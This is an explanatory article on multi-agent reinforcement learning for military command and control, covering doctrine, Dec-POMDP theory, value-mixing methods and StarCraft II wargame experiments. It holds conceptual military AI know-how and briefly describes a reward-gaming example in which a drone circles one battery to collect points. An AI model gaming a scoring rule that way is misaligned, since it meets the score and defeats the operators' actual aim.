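# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in military command and control across land, sea, air, space and cyber

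## Command and control, multi-domain operations and the jobs proposed for learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and each agent's actions affect the others' results. Military researchers want to apply it to command and control (C2), which covers the authority to decide and give orders and the means of directing and monitoring their execution. They have proposed that such agents draft plans, play the enemy in wargames and steer groups of uncrewed vehicles. Interest has grown along with multi-domain operations (MDO), which combine effects on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace to achieve a common goal. Most of the published evidence comes from simulation, and much of the dispute is about how far it applies to real forces and who is responsible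 for the outcome when it doesn't.

### From a mission to an order

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) distinguishes command from control. Command belongs to a person and is an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that carries personal responsibility. Control is narrower, covering authority over part of what subordinate organisations do and the duty to see that they carry out orders. A staff often exercises control on the commander's behalf. Software could take over parts of that staff work, but the doctrine's account of command does not provide for a program to hold command.

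A headquarters plans a mission in a fairly fixed sequence of steps, which the US Army calls the military decision-making process. Suppose a task force has to reopen a strait that an enemy has closed with missile batteries on the coast. The staff first analyzes what the order requires, what the enemy has there, which forces are available, how much time remains and what the rules of engagement forbid. It then drafts several courses of action (COAs), candidate plans that specify which units do what, where and in what order. One COA might destroy the batteries from the air before any ship enters the strait, while another might land troops on the headland.

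The staff then wargames each COA. Part of the staff plays the enemy, and the two sides talk or play through the COA move by move to find where it fails. The staff compares the remaining COAs on criteria such as time, risk and expected losses, the commander picks one (often after changing it), and the staff writes the order. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the US Army's practical experience, warns that mistakes in the early steps cause more trouble the longer planning goes on.

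During execution, the staff follows events on the common operational picture (COP), a shared view of the location and condition of friendly and enemy forces. It also keeps a synchronisation matrix, a table of who should be doing what and when. NATO acknowledges that in complex operations this table can quickly outgrow a single document. When events depart from the plan, there is rarely time to restart planning, so US Army staffs use a shortened method. According to The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a commercial summary of Army doctrine, staffs use the full process to find the best solution and the shortened one to find a timely and effective solution within the commander's intent. The shortened method saves time by leaving out the formal comparison of courses of action, so armies were already trading quality for speed well before anyone proposed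 using learning agents in headquarters.

### Multi-domain operations

NATO calls an operation "joint" when at least two services take part, as when an army and a navy land troops on a beach. The multi-domain concept shifts the focus from services to effects and adds organisations outside the armed forces, such as a satellite company or a port authority. NATO defines multi-domain operations as the orchestration of military activities across all domains, synchronised with non-military activities, to create "converging effects at the speed of relevance" (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *Multi-Domain Operations and Digital Transformation*, 2025).

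The line between joint and multi-domain operations is less sharp than the definitions suggest, since joint forces have relied on satellites for decades. The main difference is that multi-domain operations require closer coordination. In *No Trust, No Command*, Luzeaux, a French major general who advises NATO's transformation commander, describes current C2 as mostly deconfliction, which means keeping units out of one another's way, plus synchronisation that planners arrange beforehand. Luzeaux wants synchronisation to become continuous, with planning and execution happening together.

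That is hard because operations in each domain take different amounts of time. A cyber effect can take hold in milliseconds, though getting into the network may have taken months. Arming aircraft, briefing their crews and flying the mission takes hours. A frigate at 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a ship in the wrong place may need days to get into position. A satellite in low orbit can observe the strait for a few minutes at a time, and its orbit determines when.

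Suppose the only satellite pass that can confirm damage to the missile batteries comes at 14:10. The strike has to land shortly before then, and the cyber team has to blind the coastal radar just before the strike and no earlier, because the enemy will notice and start repairs. The aircraft take off at 11:00. The ship that will use the opening left port two days ago, before anyone could be sure the cyber access would still be available. Bad weather then delays the ship by six hours. The aircraft can wait, but the cyber access might be lost by then, and the satellite will have passed. Delaying the whole plan by six hours therefore doesn't work, and the staff may need a different one.

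The American, NATO and British versions of multi-domain operations (MDO) differ in emphasis and maturity. The US Army's March 2025 field manual, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), treats MDO as the Army's contribution to joint campaigns. If deterrence fails, Army and joint forces are to penetrate the enemy's long-range defences, break them up, exploit the resulting freedom of movement, and then return to competition short of war on better terms.

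Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for linking selected American assets across the five domains and connecting them with international partners, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. It covers many projects and is not a single system. It was called JADC2 until 2023, when the Pentagon added the first C as a signal to allies, according to Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced a first working version, which officials called "minimum viable", according to Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*. In April 2025, six years into the effort, GAO (2025) found that the services were pursuing projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. The name was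 still in use in April 2026, when The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) called the initiative a cornerstone of work with allies.

NATO's members approved their MDO concept on 19 May 2023. JAPCC's *The Alliance’s Transition to Multi-Domain Operations* presents the approval as the formal move away from a service-centred approach. The alliance's operations doctrine did not include MDO until its August 2025 edition, which still describes it as a developing concept. *Synchronization in Multi Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's centre for civil-military cooperation (CIMIC-COE), describes the companion idea of Cross-Domain Command, which stresses the responsibility and mindset of commanders.

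The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), a concept note meant to guide development until about 2030, states plainly that existing British C2 is inadequate for what Britain terms an "integrated force". The note calls for C2 to be resilient, networked, adaptable, integrated and "artificial intelligence-enabled". It also calls for people to remain central to C2, for their judgement, for ethical limits, and because they can carry on when the technology fails.

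### What a learning agent does

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For example, one agent might fly a simulated reconnaissance drone over the strait. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers for the drone's position, fuel and any radar contacts. It then picks an action, such as turning, climbing, switching on the radar or going home. The simulator calculates what happens next and returns a reward, which the designers might set at +1 for finding a missile battery and −10 for losing the drone. An episode is one run, from launch until the drone lands, crashes or runs out of time.

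The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network. At first it acts almost randomly. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Over thousands or millions of episodes, the drone may learn to search well.

The total that training pushes up is normally a discounted sum,

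G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This looks like a technicality, but it matters a good deal when the domains run on different clocks. With γ at 0.99 and one step per second, a reward a minute away keeps about 55% of its value, and a reward an hour away keeps practically none. An agent with those settings would get almost no training signal for sending a ship on a two-day passage. Designers can lengthen the time step, but then the fast events vanish inside it. They can push γ closer to 1, and then it becomes harder to tell which of many thousands of actions earned the reward.

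The scoring rule, or reward function, represents the mission's aim, but training maximises the score exactly as the rule defines it. If the drone earns a point every time it detects a battery, not just the first time, the highest-scoring policy may be to circle one battery until the fuel runs low.

MARL puts several such learners into one simulator. One drone's reward for turning north then depends on whether another has already gone there. The agents may share a reward, as a team does, or have opposed rewards, like the two sides of a wargame. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation, and its surroundings change as the others learn, so team learning requires different mathematics from single-agent learning.

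### Planning aid, simulated enemy, controller

Learning agents have been proposed for different points in the planning cycle, but people often argue about these proposals as if they were all the same.

When MARL is used as a planning aid, it runs before the commander issues the order. The staff loads the forces' starting positions, or laydown, into a simulator. Trained agents play the friendly units, and the software turns their more successful runs into COAs for the staff to review. Luzeaux's planned architecture includes functions that generate COAs and check them against rules of engagement, political restrictions, possible collateral damage, supplies and risk tolerance, while people keep authority and accountability. He leaves the method open, so a learned policy would compete with older search techniques and language models. The commander makes the decision and can reject every option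 on the list. But a commander in a hurry may be less likely to ask what is missing from it, so the people who built the simulator and wrote the reward function can influence the choice.

Agents that simulate the enemy would be used in the wargaming step. NATO already advises commanders that they may form a red team, an impartial group that can use wargaming to attack the logic of a plan. People can play only a limited number of rounds in a day, but trained opponents could fight the same COA thousands of times from slightly different starting positions, so the staff could see where it tends to fail. The agent makes no decisions about real forces, because the staff interprets the results and the commander decides whether to change the plan. A bad agent can still do harm indirectly, by making a weak plan look sound if it exploits quirks of the simulator or fights less cleverly than the actual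 enemy would.

A controller acts during execution. The commander sets the task, the area and the limits, and the policy then chooses the moves of each drone, boat or vehicle, several times a second if necessary. A person still decides to send the group out. Depending on the arrangement, a person might approve every target, approve a type of target in advance, or only watch with the power to stop the mission. The fewer choices that person can make in time to affect the mission, the more the controller decides in practice, regardless of who formally has authority. In NATO doctrine, a commander delegates authority to a subordinate commander, who remains responsible to the superior for carrying out the task. A neural network can't be responsible to anyone, so responsibility has to stay with people, and which people is a separate legal question.

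Luzeaux would tie the degree of automation to the quality of the data. When confidence in the operational picture is high, some recommendations and coordination could run automatically. As confidence falls, people would do more of the checking, and below some threshold the software should stop optimising as though the picture were reliable.

The same trained policy might serve in more than one of these jobs, but evidence that it works in one does not show that it works in another. A planning aid whose plans fail three times in ten could still be useful if the staff catches the failures, but a controller that fails as often probably would not be.

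### The argument from speed

Proponents start from the premise that in combat, the side that understands and acts sooner makes the other side react. NATO calls the ability to grasp the situation "quicker than the opponent" the key to successful C2. Proponents usually cite the OODA loop of the American strategist John Boyd, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side acts before the slower one can complete its cycle. Kim applies this idea to the Pacific in *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare*. According to Kim, China's Multi-Domain Precision Warfare would use artificial intelligence to produce targeting information faster than an opponent can respond, and the American answer is to combine effects "at a tempo and scale that competitors cannot match".

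Scale is the other argument for using learning agents. The UK Ministry of Defence expects lethal effect to come increasingly from a dispersed mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous assets. It also wants headquarters to become smaller and more scattered, because long-range missiles and drone swarms threaten large fixed ones. That leaves fewer people in any one place to direct more units. Adding units also multiplies the options. Ten units with five choices each have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, at every step. A staff that compares three courses of action examines very few of these possibilities. Learning agents offer a way to explore more of them without trying every combination.

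The case for faster planning is stronger when it rests on the quality of plans rather than on tempo alone. Staffs under time pressure already skip the comparison of COAs. Software that could run the comparison in minutes would recover some of the quality lost by skipping it, so staffs would no longer have to trade care for speed. But the comparison would be only as good as the simulator and reward function behind it.

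Doubts about speed come partly from inside the same institutions. NATO Allied Command Transformation argues that the aim should shift from faster individual loops to effects that arrive together. In the strait, a cyber attack that comes twenty minutes early is worse than one on time. The UK Ministry of Defence thinks the OODA cycle suits situations where cause and effect are reasonably predictable. In complex situations it recommends taking small probing steps and watching the results, because confidence in a first decision is misplaced there, however quickly it was made. Kim expects automated sensing and data fusion to increase the burden of decision on leaders, who must also judge when to trust the output and when to override it. Luzeaux, who favours faster decisions, thinks the most dangerous failure of digital command systems is displaying certainty where none exists. He would sometimes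 prefer a less efficient plan that survives the loss of data.

Critics of MDO as a whole also say that it takes working communications for granted. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 commentary that accuses new operational concepts in general of overconfidence in technology, especially in connectivity during combat. The Army replied that its wargames against major powers already assume degraded, intermittent or failed communications, and that it does not rely on technology alone to cope. This reply addresses the charge that the Army overlooked the problem, but it does not show that a fast, tightly synchronised plan would still work when communications fail.

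The value of a faster decision also depends on how much of the total delay comes from deciding. If planning takes twelve hours and the ship then sails for forty-eight, cutting planning to one hour saves eleven of the sixty hours. If hostile drones are ninety seconds away, a person may need most of that time to understand and approve a response. The case for speed is therefore strongest for the controller, the job in which people have the least time to check what the software is doing.

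## What theory says about teams that learn

A mission becomes a mathematical problem once someone fixes who acts, what each actor can do and see, and what counts as success. For a team, the standard form is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It describes agents that share one reward while each observes only part of the situation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a list of nine items:

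⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

Suppose the force in the strait consists of a jamming aircraft, a strike aircraft and a frigate, facing a missile battery on the coast. The symbols then have these meanings:

- I is the set of agents, three in this case.
- S is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation, including facts that nobody on the friendly side knows, such as where the battery is hiding. A probability distribution over starting states, b₀, covers the possible laydowns.
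- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a contains one choice for each agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′, for example the chance that the battery's radar goes blind when the jammer transmits.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. All three agents receive the same number.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive. The frigate gets radar contacts and the jammer picks up radio emissions.
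- O(a, s′, o) is the probability of the observations o after a has led to s′. Fog, decoys and bad sensors enter the model at this point.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the mission ends.
- γ is the discount factor.

A solution gives each agent a policy that maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. The history matters because an empty radar screen means something different if it showed a launcher five minutes ago. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

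Real forces fit this model imperfectly, partly because the set I is fixed. A sunk frigate is easy to represent as a state in which its actions do nothing, but a replacement of another class arriving on day three is hard to represent unless the designers allowed for it from the start. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), reviewing the field for the US Army Research Laboratory, note that most simulations keep team composition and capabilities fixed, and that the resulting policies do not generalise to altered teams.

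### Why nobody can compute the best plan

In work from the early 2000s, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. No algorithm can solve the hardest problems in NEXP in time polynomial in the problem's size, n, and the best methods probably need doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For a single decision-maker who sees the full state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. With a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential rather than doubly exponential time.

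Bernstein and colleagues' proof shows why the problem is hard by turning a puzzle, in which tiles must cover an enormous grid so that neighbouring tiles match, into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square and must choose a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. Because neither agent knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both policies contain the same complete, valid tiling. They therefore have to settle in advance what each will do, allowing for every situation the other might be in. Two aircraft crews that lose radio contact are in roughly the same position.

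The number of possible policies grows rapidly with the length of the mission. Suppose each of the two aircraft has three actions and observes after every step whether the enemy radar is on or off. In a three-step mission, an aircraft can face seven observation histories, so it has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million. In a ten-step mission, each aircraft can face 1,023 histories, and there are about 10⁹⁷⁶ pairs of policies.

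Teams may still learn useful policies. The theorem concerns finding the exact optimum on the hardest problems, and a tiling puzzle is unusually hard. Military problems are often easier because their parts interact less. A jammer and a frigate 200 miles apart, for example, hardly affect each other for much of the mission. A staff would also welcome a plan that beats its own best draft, even if the plan isn't optimal. Amato adds that most real problems can't be solved exactly anyway. However, Amato knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm that provably reaches the best joint policy when agents see only part of the state. If a trained team does badly, its designers can't easily tell whether the mission is hard or the training got stuck.

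Communication changes the problem more than the number of units does. If links were instant, free and noiseless, every unit could report every observation, and the team could be treated as one decision-maker with a partial view. Amato notes that sharing everything would then be optimal. If an enemy jams the links, the force again faces the harder class of problem.

### One commander or a team

A designer who trusts the communication links can train one network to receive all the reports and issue all the orders, but the number of possible orders can become unmanageable. Five unit groups that can each hold or attack one of nine areas have ten options apiece, which gives a manageable 10⁵, or 100,000, joint orders at each step. If each group can instead hold or attack any point on a 256 by 256 map, it has 65,537 options, and the number of joint orders is about 10²⁴. A computer that scored a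 billion of them per second would need around 38 million years for one step.

A central network can avoid enumerating every combination by choosing for one group at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. This takes about 330,000 scores per step. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, works this way, with one agent controlling all its units. The alternative is a true team of five policies, each choosing from its own 65,537 options based on its own observations. This requires the same amount of scoring, but no group has to wait for the others' choices.

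Many of the "C2 agents" in the military literature are central commanders, though they aren't always labelled that way. In *Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Utilizing Centralized Training*, Sharma, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) give an example of decentralised execution in which a single policy takes in the state of the environment and returns one vector with an action for every agent. In Amato's terms, that is centralised execution. Games encourage this design because a StarCraft player sees through all of their units at once. US Army researchers chose StarCraft II partly because its control structure "in some elements resembles military command and control", according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021).

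The difference matters because a centralised policy usually can't be divided among the agents afterwards. Amato counts the possible policies for four agents, each with four actions and five observations, over a history of ten steps. The number of decentralised policies has about 24 million digits, while the number of centralised ones has about 2 × 10²⁸ digits. Nearly all of the extra policies make one agent's action depend on something that only another agent has seen. Good results from a central commander are therefore weak evidence of how the same force would fight with its communication links down.

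### Training together and acting apart

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the simulator gives the learning algorithm the true state, all observations and all actions. After training, each agent keeps only its own policy and acts on its own history. In the strait, the algorithm can use the battery's true position to evaluate the frigate's moves, though the frigate's policy never receives that position.

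Many of these methods use actors, which are the agents' policies, and a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow. Two influential early methods gave the critic only the true state. Amato argues that this is a mistake whenever agents have a partial view. If the critic always has the battery's location, a reconnaissance flight changes nothing relevant in the state, so the critic assigns the flight no value and training will not teach the team to look before it shoots. Giving the critic the agents' histories as well as the state fixes this. The error can go unnoticed because state-only critics do fine on the StarCraft benchmark, where agents see nearly everything.

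A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agents' actions led to success, a problem called credit assignment. If the battery is destroyed, all three agents receive the same reward, even if the frigate contributed nothing.

Consider the two aircraft alone. Each must choose at the same moment to attack, hold or withdraw, and for the jammer "attack" means flying close and jamming. The team scores 8 if both attack, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. One way to measure the jammer's contribution is to compare the actual result with what the team would have got on average from the jammer's own alternatives, keeping the strike aircraft's action fixed:

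creditᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Q is the critic's estimate of the team's total reward, h is all the histories, πᵢ gives the agent's probability of each alternative a′ᵢ, and a₋ᵢ is the others' actions. If both aircraft attacked, Q is 8. A jammer that picks among its three actions at random would have averaged (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3, so the jammer's credit is 8 − (−5.3), or about 13.3. COMA, an early actor-critic method, is based on this comparison. Later methods usually outperform COMA, but the comparison is still a clear way to present the problem.

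### Value mixing, and a team that never attacks

Another family of methods gives each agent its own scoring function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) and combines the scores into a team value Qₜₒₜ during training. The simplest, VDN (value decomposition networks), adds them up. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, introduced, allows more complicated combinations on one condition:

Qₜₒₜ = fₛ(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂Qₜₒₜ/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

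The condition, called monotonicity, is that raising any agent's score can never lower the team's. So if each agent picks the action it scores highest, the team gets the joint action with the highest Qₜₒₜ. With five groups and ten options, finding that joint action takes 50 look-ups instead of 100,000. A mixing network computes f, and a second network sets its weights from the true state s and keeps them non-negative, which enforces the condition. Training adjusts all the networks together to shrink the squared gap between Qₜₒₜ and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next step. When acting, each agent needs only its own Qᵢ, so the mixing network can be left in the simulator. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on small StarCraft II battles, QMIX outperformed both VDN and agents that learned independently.

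The two-aircraft example shows how an additive fit can fail. Suppose training samples all nine combinations of actions equally often. For each aircraft, attacking then earns −5.3 on average, while holding or withdrawing earns −4. The overall average is −4.4. The best additive fit scores a combination by adding the two aircraft's averages and subtracting the overall one. Joint attack gets −5.3 − 5.3 + 4.4 = −6.2, and joint holding gets −4 − 4 + 4.4 = −3.6. Each aircraft therefore stays back, and the team never earns the reward of 8 for attacking together.

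In *QTRAN*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on a game with exactly these payoffs and unlabelled actions. They used purely random exploration so that every method trained on every combination of actions.

| Joint action | True payoff | Additive fit | Trained VDN | Trained QMIX | Trained QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 8 | −6.2 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8.00 |
| Only one attacks | −12 | −4.9 | −3.9 to −4.7 | −8.08 | −12.0 |
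| Neither attacks | 0 | −3.6 | −3.0 to −3.6 | about 0 | about 0 |

QMIX's −8.08 arises when training ranks holding above attacking for each aircraft. Monotonicity then prevents joint attack from scoring higher than a lone attack, and the closest fit under that ranking gives all five combinations that include an attack their average, (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8. A better monotonic fit ranks attacking first. It scores joint attack at 8 and everything else at −6, for a total squared error of 288 instead of 320. Training missed this fit, probably because attacking looks worse on average while the partner is still acting at random. The failure therefore comes partly from what the mixer can represent and partly from the solution training reaches.

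Rashid and colleagues acknowledged that QMIX can't perfectly represent cases in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. This limitation matters for multi-domain operations, which are meant to combine simultaneous effects that are worthless or dangerous on their own. It matters less if the agents can act in sequence, for example if a jammer goes first and a strike aircraft can observe the result before committing.

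Several later methods address the problem:

- *Weighted QMIX* (2020) counts errors on promising joint actions more heavily than errors on the rest. Some choice of weights always recovers the best joint action, though Amato notes that the convergence proof covers only an idealised version with full observation.
- QTRAN learns the true joint value separately and requires the sum of the agents' scores to agree with it only about which joint action is best.
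- QPLEX uses an architecture that can represent every team value for which the agents' individual best choices add up to the best joint choice. Amato counts it among the strongest current methods, but points out that common implementations lose some of that generality by using the state in place of the histories.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, take the simpler approach of dropping the monotonicity constraint. They prove that, in a one-step game with a known payoff, wrong solutions become unstable and learning moves away from them if agents mostly follow their current best guess and explore only a little. Under uniformly random exploration, the unconstrained version fails too, so how the agents explore matters as much as the architecture. They also describe QTRAN as unstable and QPLEX as overly complex in practice.

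Son and colleagues' second experiment partly supports the criticism of instability. Predators on a grid earned a point for catching prey together and received a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. The basic version of QTRAN never reached a positive score at the largest penalty, while a modified version's scores kept rising.

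### Shared policies, hierarchy and messages

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and needs no decomposition of the team's value. Each update maximises

min(ρ·Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Adv)

where Adv, the advantage, says how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip keeps updates small. With ε at 0.2, an action that had a 30% chance gains nothing from the current batch once its chance has reached 36%.

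In the multi-agent version, MAPPO, all agents can share one critic and often one policy network. Five identical drones that share a network give it five times as much experience as one drone would. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reported that PPO with little tuning matched more specialised methods on four benchmarks: a simple particle world, StarCraft battles, simulated football and the card game Hanabi. A variant whose critic uses only local information does about as well, according to Amato, so the central critic may not be the reason for the success. Sharing a policy network suits a swarm better than a mixed force. For a mixed force, designers can add an identity number to the input so that one network behaves differently for a jammer and a frigate, or they can train separate networks one after another. Training them in turn has been proven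 to bring steady improvement, but the proof assumes full observation and guarantees only that the agents reach a point where none can gain by changing its policy alone.

Hierarchy helps agents learn when rewards arrive long after the action. A macro-action such as "sail to this point" turns a two-day passage, 172,800 decisions at one per second, into a single decision. Macro-actions can last different lengths of time, which suits multi-domain forces, and because people can define them, they are easier to explain than long sequences of small moves. A macro-action called "jam and strike together" would also solve the problem of the two aircraft, if someone thought of it beforehand and the aircraft can carry it out in sync. Other designs add a manager that hands out subgoals or assigns agents to tasks. This is more like a headquarters, but Amato points out that the manager needs information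 about the other agents during the mission, so these systems depend on communication links just as a central commander does.

Agents can also learn what to tell each other. In DIAL, an early method, agents exchange continuous signals during training so that the receiver's errors can be used to correct the sender's messages. In operation, they switch to discrete messages. Later methods reduce communication. In one, VBC, an agent asks for information only when its two best actions score nearly the same, and the others answer only if their message could change its choice. This would help on a crowded military channel. A more ambitious approach is a learned common operational picture, in which agents try to rebuild the shared view from partial reports.

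### Partners that keep changing

All of these methods, including PPO, have to cope with non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's surroundings shift as its partners learn. Let p be the probability that the strike aircraft attacks. Attacking is then worth 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 to the jammer, and staying back is worth −12p, so attacking is better only when p is above 3/8. If the strike aircraft attacks half the time, the jammer should attack. If training then lowers p to a fifth, the jammer should stay back, even though its earlier experience favored attacking. Two aircraft that begin by choosing at random attack a third of the time, just under the threshold, so each has a reason to attack less, which gives the other a reason to do the same.

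The oldest approach, independent Q-learning, treats partners as part of the environment. It has no guarantee of converging, though it often works tolerably well. Some optimistic variants learn more from better-than-expected results than from worse ones, on the assumption that a partner's mistakes caused the bad results. The most extreme version keeps only the best result each action has ever produced. It would learn to attack in the aircraft game. But if jamming worked only one time in five against the real radar, the same rule would still value the attack by its one success and keep sending the aircraft in.

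Sharma and colleagues write that a critic with access to everyone's observations and actions makes the environment stationary. This is true of the physics, since the same joint action in the same state leads to the same range of results, but the values the critic has to learn depend on what the partners will do next, so they shift as the partners learn. Amato is more cautious and reports that teams with central critics often perform about the same as teams without them, and sometimes worse.

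### When the enemy learns as well

A Dec-POMDP treats the enemy as a part of the environment that follows fixed habits. The team can then learn to exploit those habits, which is one way a weak plan can look sound in simulation. If the enemy adapts, no single policy is best any longer. Asher and colleagues describe at least two sides that each try to stay ahead of the other's plans and predictions.

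Game theory replaces the best policy with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Suppose the attacker can land north or south of the strait and the defender can guard only one side. Any fixed choice loses to an enemy who learns it, so at equilibrium both sides choose at random with equal probability. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, and all equilibria give the same average result. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that finding an equilibrium in such a game is equivalent to linear programming, which computers do efficiently. But the computing time still grows with the size of the game, and two commanders with 100,000 joint orders each already face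 ten billion combinations in a single step.

For games too large to write down, developers use self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does, and nobody has to script an enemy. However, simple self-play can go in circles. For example, the attacker learns to land in the north, the defender learns to guard it, the attacker switches to the south, and the defender follows. Developers can reduce this cycling by training the agent against past versions as well as the latest one. Even a true equilibrium would protect only against being outplayed within the simulator's rules. Developers have to use testing and formal verification to check separately whether a policy obeys its rules of engagement.

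The guarantees weaken when each side is itself a team. Suppose two landing parties cannot communicate, and succeed only if they land on the same side of the strait and the defender guards the other. If they could share a coin toss, they would succeed half the time. If each tosses its own coin, they succeed only a quarter of the time, and no other independent strategy guarantees more. In a worse equilibrium, both parties always land in the north and the defender always guards the north. The attack always fails, but neither party can improve the result by switching alone. Self-play between teams could settle there and appear to have converged.

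*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) settles how hard such games are to solve in general. A game between two individual players can be solved in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete when a team faces a single opponent, and PPAD-complete when two teams have as few as two players each. Problems in both classes always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. PPAD, the larger class, also contains the problem of finding equilibria in games where the players' interests are not directly opposed. The result also holds for approximate equilibria if the required precision rises with the size of the game. Whether the problem is easier at a fixed, rough precision remains open. The paper also cites earlier work in which natural learning algorithms failed to converge in two-against-two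 games, and offers its theorem as an explanation.

These are again worst-case results, and self-play between teams may still find strong plans. But a planning aid that pits two learning teams against each other lacks the assurance that a two-player equilibrium would give. One partial remedy is to let teammates agree on a randomly chosen plan before they lose contact, which researchers have done with considerable success in games with several moves. For the landing parties, this could be as simple as a sealed envelope with "north" or "south" inside, which restores the 50% as long as the defender doesn't read it.

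## Simulated battles commanded by learning agents

In most military experiments, only one side learns, which avoids the difficulties of having two learning teams. The other side follows a script or hand-written rules, and researchers measure how often the learner beats it. This makes training practical, but every result depends heavily on the opponent, map and scoring rule the researchers chose.

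### StarCraft II as a military testbed

The US Army Research Laboratory began one of the best-documented programmes of this kind in late 2019. In *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) explain that American military research projects had built planning tools since the 1990s from hand-written rules, optimisation and game-solving algorithms. These tools worked as long as the problem matched their designers' description, but revising that description by hand for each new weapon or tactic was slow and expensive. The researchers wanted an agent that learned from simulated battles because it might adapt to new weapons and tactics without this manual work.

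The team's test case was TigerClaw, an exercise written by military experts at Fort Benning in Georgia. An armoured task force, Blue, has to cross a dry riverbed, destroy the Red defenders and seize an objective on the far side. The researchers rebuilt the exercise in StarCraft II, on a map where units can cross the riverbed at only a few points. They used the game's siege tanks to represent Abrams tanks and its Banshee aircraft to represent army aviation. They took weapon ranges from open sources but had to estimate how much damage each unit could deal and absorb, and they aimed for a balanced fight. Their choices partly determined how hard the battle was, so a win in the simulation doesn't predict how a real task force would perform.

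The "artificial commander" was a single network that gave orders to all the Blue units, so it was a central commander rather than a team in the Dec-POMDP sense. It earned 10 points for each Blue unit that crossed the riverbed and 10 for each Red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each Blue unit destroyed or driven back across. Red followed either a script or the game's built-in program, which launched an all-out attack. After 8,000 practice battles, the agent fought 100 test battles. It scored slightly higher on average than a human player did in ten games, and it lost fewer units.

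A year later, the agents no longer outperformed the human in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022). Each agent trained for about 112,000 battles, fourteen times as many as in the earlier study. Blue had 16 units and Red had 17.

| Commander of Blue | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 |
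| RL with curriculum, map images | 2.94 | 13.17 |
| RL with curriculum, unit data only | 10.66 | 13.08 |
| Plain RL, map images | 13.57 | 15.02 |
| Plain RL, unit data only | 11.22 | 12.33 |

Plain reinforcement learning was much less effective in the later experiment. The two experiments differed in their inputs and controls (the later agents could aim only at the cells of a three-by-three grid), so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the drop suggests that the early win over a human may not be robust.

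The "curriculum" in the table came from a recording of one human game. Training began with the last 5% or so of that game, when the agent had only a few Red units left to destroy. Once it had fought at least 50 battles with scores close to the human's, the starting point moved back by a fifth of the game, and this was repeated until the agent played from the beginning. The curriculum cut Blue's losses to the human level, but only when the agent also saw images that included the terrain. Waytowich and colleagues describe the result as matching the human expert. The agent did match the human's losses, but it left about four of Red's 17 units standing, while the human destroyed them all.

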